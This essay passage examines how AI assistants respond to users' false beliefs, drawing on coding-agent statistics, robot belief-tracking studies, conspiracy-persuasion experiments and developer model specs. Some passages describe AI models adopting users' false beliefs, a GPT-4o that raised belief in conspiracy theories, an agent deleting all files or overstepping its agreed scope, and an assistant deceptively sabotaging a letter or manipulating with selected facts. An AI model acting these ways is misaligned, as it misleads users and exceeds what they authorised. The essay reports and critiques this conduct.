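| Followed the instruction literally | 22 | 46.8% |
| Asked for clarification but accepted the user's picture of the problem | 16 | 34.0% |
| Recognised the gap and acted on it | 9 | 19.1% |

With so few sessions, the true figure for the last row could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. The researchers chose only sessions with more than eight turns, which may include more misunderstandings than shorter ones. Of the 47 instructions, 24 were merely incomplete, which need not involve a false belief. Still, as in the benchmark, agents often didn't question the premise of a request.

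### Staying silent until a belief matters

An assistant that corrected every false belief it noticed would be tiresome. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulated household robot could tell when a false belief mattered. In one scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing as long as his mistake doesn't affect what he is doing. Once he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should fetch it from the refrigerator.

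Models that controlled the robot directly did badly. GPT-5.4 completed the task in 3.8% of episodes. It intervened at the right time in 10.6% of the episodes where someone needed help, and correctly stayed silent in 99.5% of the others. The 99.5% means little by itself, since a model called OneThinker got a perfect score for silence by never acting.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, MindClaw, keeps a table that records where each object is and where each person thinks it is. It intervenes only if a mistaken belief prevents the person from finishing what they are doing. It completed 14.4% of the tasks and intervened at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that called for it. Without the table, it completed none. However, removing the table took away the robot's record of where objects are as well as its record of beliefs, so the experiment can't show how much the beliefs contributed.

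A false belief may also matter for one activity and not for another. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a parent comes home to find that the children have had a party and moved most of the household's objects. A robot follows the parent around, estimates which objects the parent has seen, and lists those whose location the parent probably has wrong. A language model then selects which of these to mention, depending on whether the parent wants to cook, clean or do something else.

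With one prompt, 77% of the objects the model chose were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. With another, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its choices were relevant. Kolb and colleagues prefer the more selective prompt because they expect people to find a missed reminder less annoying than a useless one. The parent in their test was simulated, so the test could not measure annoyance. The preference should also depend on the stakes. The researchers suggest that a robot could warn factory workers about hazards they haven't noticed, and a missed warning there would be much worse than an unnecessary one.

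Sometimes the robot's belief is the false one. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why the arm won't open a drawer, the robot may explain that it believes the drawer is already open. The user can reply that it is closed, and the robot corrects its record. If the robot has failed to see an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

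It makes sense for an assistant to accept a user's word about a drawer the user is looking at, but an assistant that revised its view of vaccine safety whenever a parent objected would be sycophantic. Any assistant could still explain what its view is based on. If ChatGPT had told the user who asked about Maduro's capture that its information ended in September 2024, the user would have known why its denial was wrong.

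### Answering a believer's own reasons

The programmer and David would presumably be glad to learn that they were mistaken, but someone who has believed for years that the US government planned the September 11 attacks may not be. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe the theory and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation, responding to that evidence.

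Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, so a person who began at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 would typically end at about 64. A control group, who talked to the model about something else, changed much less. The effect had not faded two months later. Just over a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still thought the theory was more likely true than not.

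A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one as misleading and the rest as true. The conversations also did not reduce belief in the theories that were correct, though there were few of these. This matters for users who hold an unusual but true belief.

The study did not compare replies to a person's own evidence with a standard set of facts, so it could not show that tailoring caused the effect. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade people without facts or evidence, and the conversations had little effect. In another, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about as well, so people were not simply deferring to a machine. A much larger 2025 study of political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a model's arguments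 added little, while filling them with information made them considerably more persuasive.

These results suggest that evidence accounts for most of the effect. Knowing what someone believes may help mainly by showing which evidence to offer. A person who doubts that burning jet fuel could bring down a steel tower needs to hear that steel weakens long before it melts, and won't learn much from the hijackers' travel records. Hackenburg's result is compatible with this, because even a chatbot that knows nothing about a person beforehand can answer the objections they raise during the conversation.

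The same technique can spread false beliefs. In 2026, Costello and colleagues released experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version's results were nearly the same. Participants rated the model more favourably when it promoted the theory. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to raise belief in the theory.

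### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have to decide how far their assistants should go in correcting people. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith and published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), revised again in August 2026, is the equivalent for ChatGPT.

Both companies want their models to start from good faith. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Assume best intentions" among the defaults in OpenAI's first version of its spec, from 2024. Later versions add that the assistant should try to understand why a user holds certain beliefs before judging them. Askell and Carlsmith warn against assuming bad intent without good reason, and suggest that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message. This would give Claude a sensible prior about the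 user's intent, since hardly any parents who ask how to delay a vaccine, for example, want their child to fall ill.

On honesty, OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic. The 2024 version of its Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its example, the assistant gives the scientific consensus about the Earth's shape, but when the user replies that the Earth is flat, it answers that everyone is entitled to their beliefs. In February 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Seek the truth together". According to a press report reproduced by Techyes, the company now wanted models to correct false statements politely instead of playing along. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following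 or pleasing the user", and they don't want Claude to tell even white lies.

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI asks models to avoid steering users with an agenda on contested questions and to help them make their own decisions. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to be balanced where informed people disagree and to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself by default, but to say plainly what the evidence shows where the evidence is clear. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be able to argue for a position in terms its supporters would accept, which is close to Caplan's ideological Turing test.

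Many disputes mix facts and values, so an assistant that tries to be balanced about the values can end up evading the facts. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *On OpenAI's Model Spec* proposes that models explicitly separate the two and say what follows if a person holds a particular value. For instance, an assistant could tell a Muslim user with diabetes how fasting affects blood sugar and help them plan for Ramadan, without taking a position on whether God requires the fast.

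Both companies also emphasise autonomy. OpenAI aims to maximise it as far as is safe and feasible, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. But they also want Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions", which gives it more reason to look beyond the literal request. OpenAI treats misunderstanding a user's goal as a risk in its own right, and gives the example of an agent that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Since September 2025, OpenAI has also asked agents to stay within a scope the user has agreed to. Under that rule, a coding agent could check which environment the programmer is using, but should not reorganise his whole computer because it thinks he is confused.

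These documents state how the companies intend their models to behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI presents its spec as a target for its models. Models can fail to acknowledge that a user holds a false belief, and they tend to adopt users' false beliefs, so their behaviour can be far from what the companies intend.

### Correct, ask or serve the goal?

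An assistant that suspects a mistake can correct it, ask about it, or pursue what the person was trying to achieve. In the missing-package example, it can do all three in one reply by checking the environment, explaining what it found and offering to switch. Choosing among them is harder when the assistant can't check whether the person is mistaken.

Suppose it gives a probability p that the user is mistaken. If it acts on this and is wrong, the cost is L. Asking costs c in time and patience. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better than acting when

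c < (1 − p) × L

Suppose an agent is 90% sure the programmer has the wrong environment, and a wrong switch would take twenty minutes to undo. The expected loss from switching without asking is two minutes, so a question that takes half a minute is worthwhile. If the mistake would be trivial to undo, the agent may as well make the switch and then say what it did.

However, the sixteen SWE-Chat sessions in which the agent asked for clarification show that many questions don't establish whether the user's belief is correct. An agent that asks "Which version should I reinstall?" assumes that the package is missing. It could test that belief by asking "Are you running the program in the environment where you installed it?"

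Asking a good question also protects against attributing the wrong belief to a user, such as assuming that a homeschooling parent distrusts vaccines. The parent can reject that inference if the assistant states it, but not if the assistant silently adjusts its advice.

Pursuing the underlying goal carries the greatest risk of paternalism. Suppose a parent asks for help writing a letter to request a vaccine delay. An assistant might reason that the parent really wants a healthy child, and so deliberately write a weak letter. That would be deception, even if the assistant were right about what the parent wants. The assistant could instead say that the evidence favours vaccinating on time, explain why, and say openly whether it will help with the letter. Defenders of autonomy would usually want it to help. Their case is weaker here than if the parent were refusing their own vaccine, because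 the child may catch the disease.

Not telling users they are wrong can also be condescending, since people who can decide what is good for them can usually cope with hearing that they made a mistake. If the agent fixes the programmer's environment without telling him, he gets a working program but will probably make the same mistake again.

Knowing a person's beliefs also makes it easier to manipulate them. An assistant that knows a parent prefers natural remedies could point out that a vaccine works by training the body's own immune system, which is true and relevant to the parent's worry. But an assistant could also choose true statements merely because they will persuade this parent, and leave out the vaccine's real side effects. An instruction to be accurate would not prevent that. A useful test from Askell and Carlsmith is whether the person would be upset to learn how the assistant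 was trying to influence them.

The options look different when a belief may be a symptom of illness. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are pumping gas into his flat and asks how to seal the vents. Helping him seal them would mean treating the gas as real, and might deepen his fear. Debating the evidence may not help either, since people tend to hold on to delusions whatever the evidence. The conspiracy study is a poor guide here because it tested beliefs that many healthy people share.

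In October 2025 OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and asked models to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. The assistant can tell the man that being afraid in his own home sounds exhausting, say that it has no evidence that anyone is poisoning him, and encourage him to talk to a doctor or someone he trusts. He could still be right about the gas, because a faulty boiler can fill a flat with carbon monoxide, which causes headaches and confusion. The assistant should therefore also ask whether he has symptoms and a working alarm, and tell him to get out and call for help if he may be in danger.
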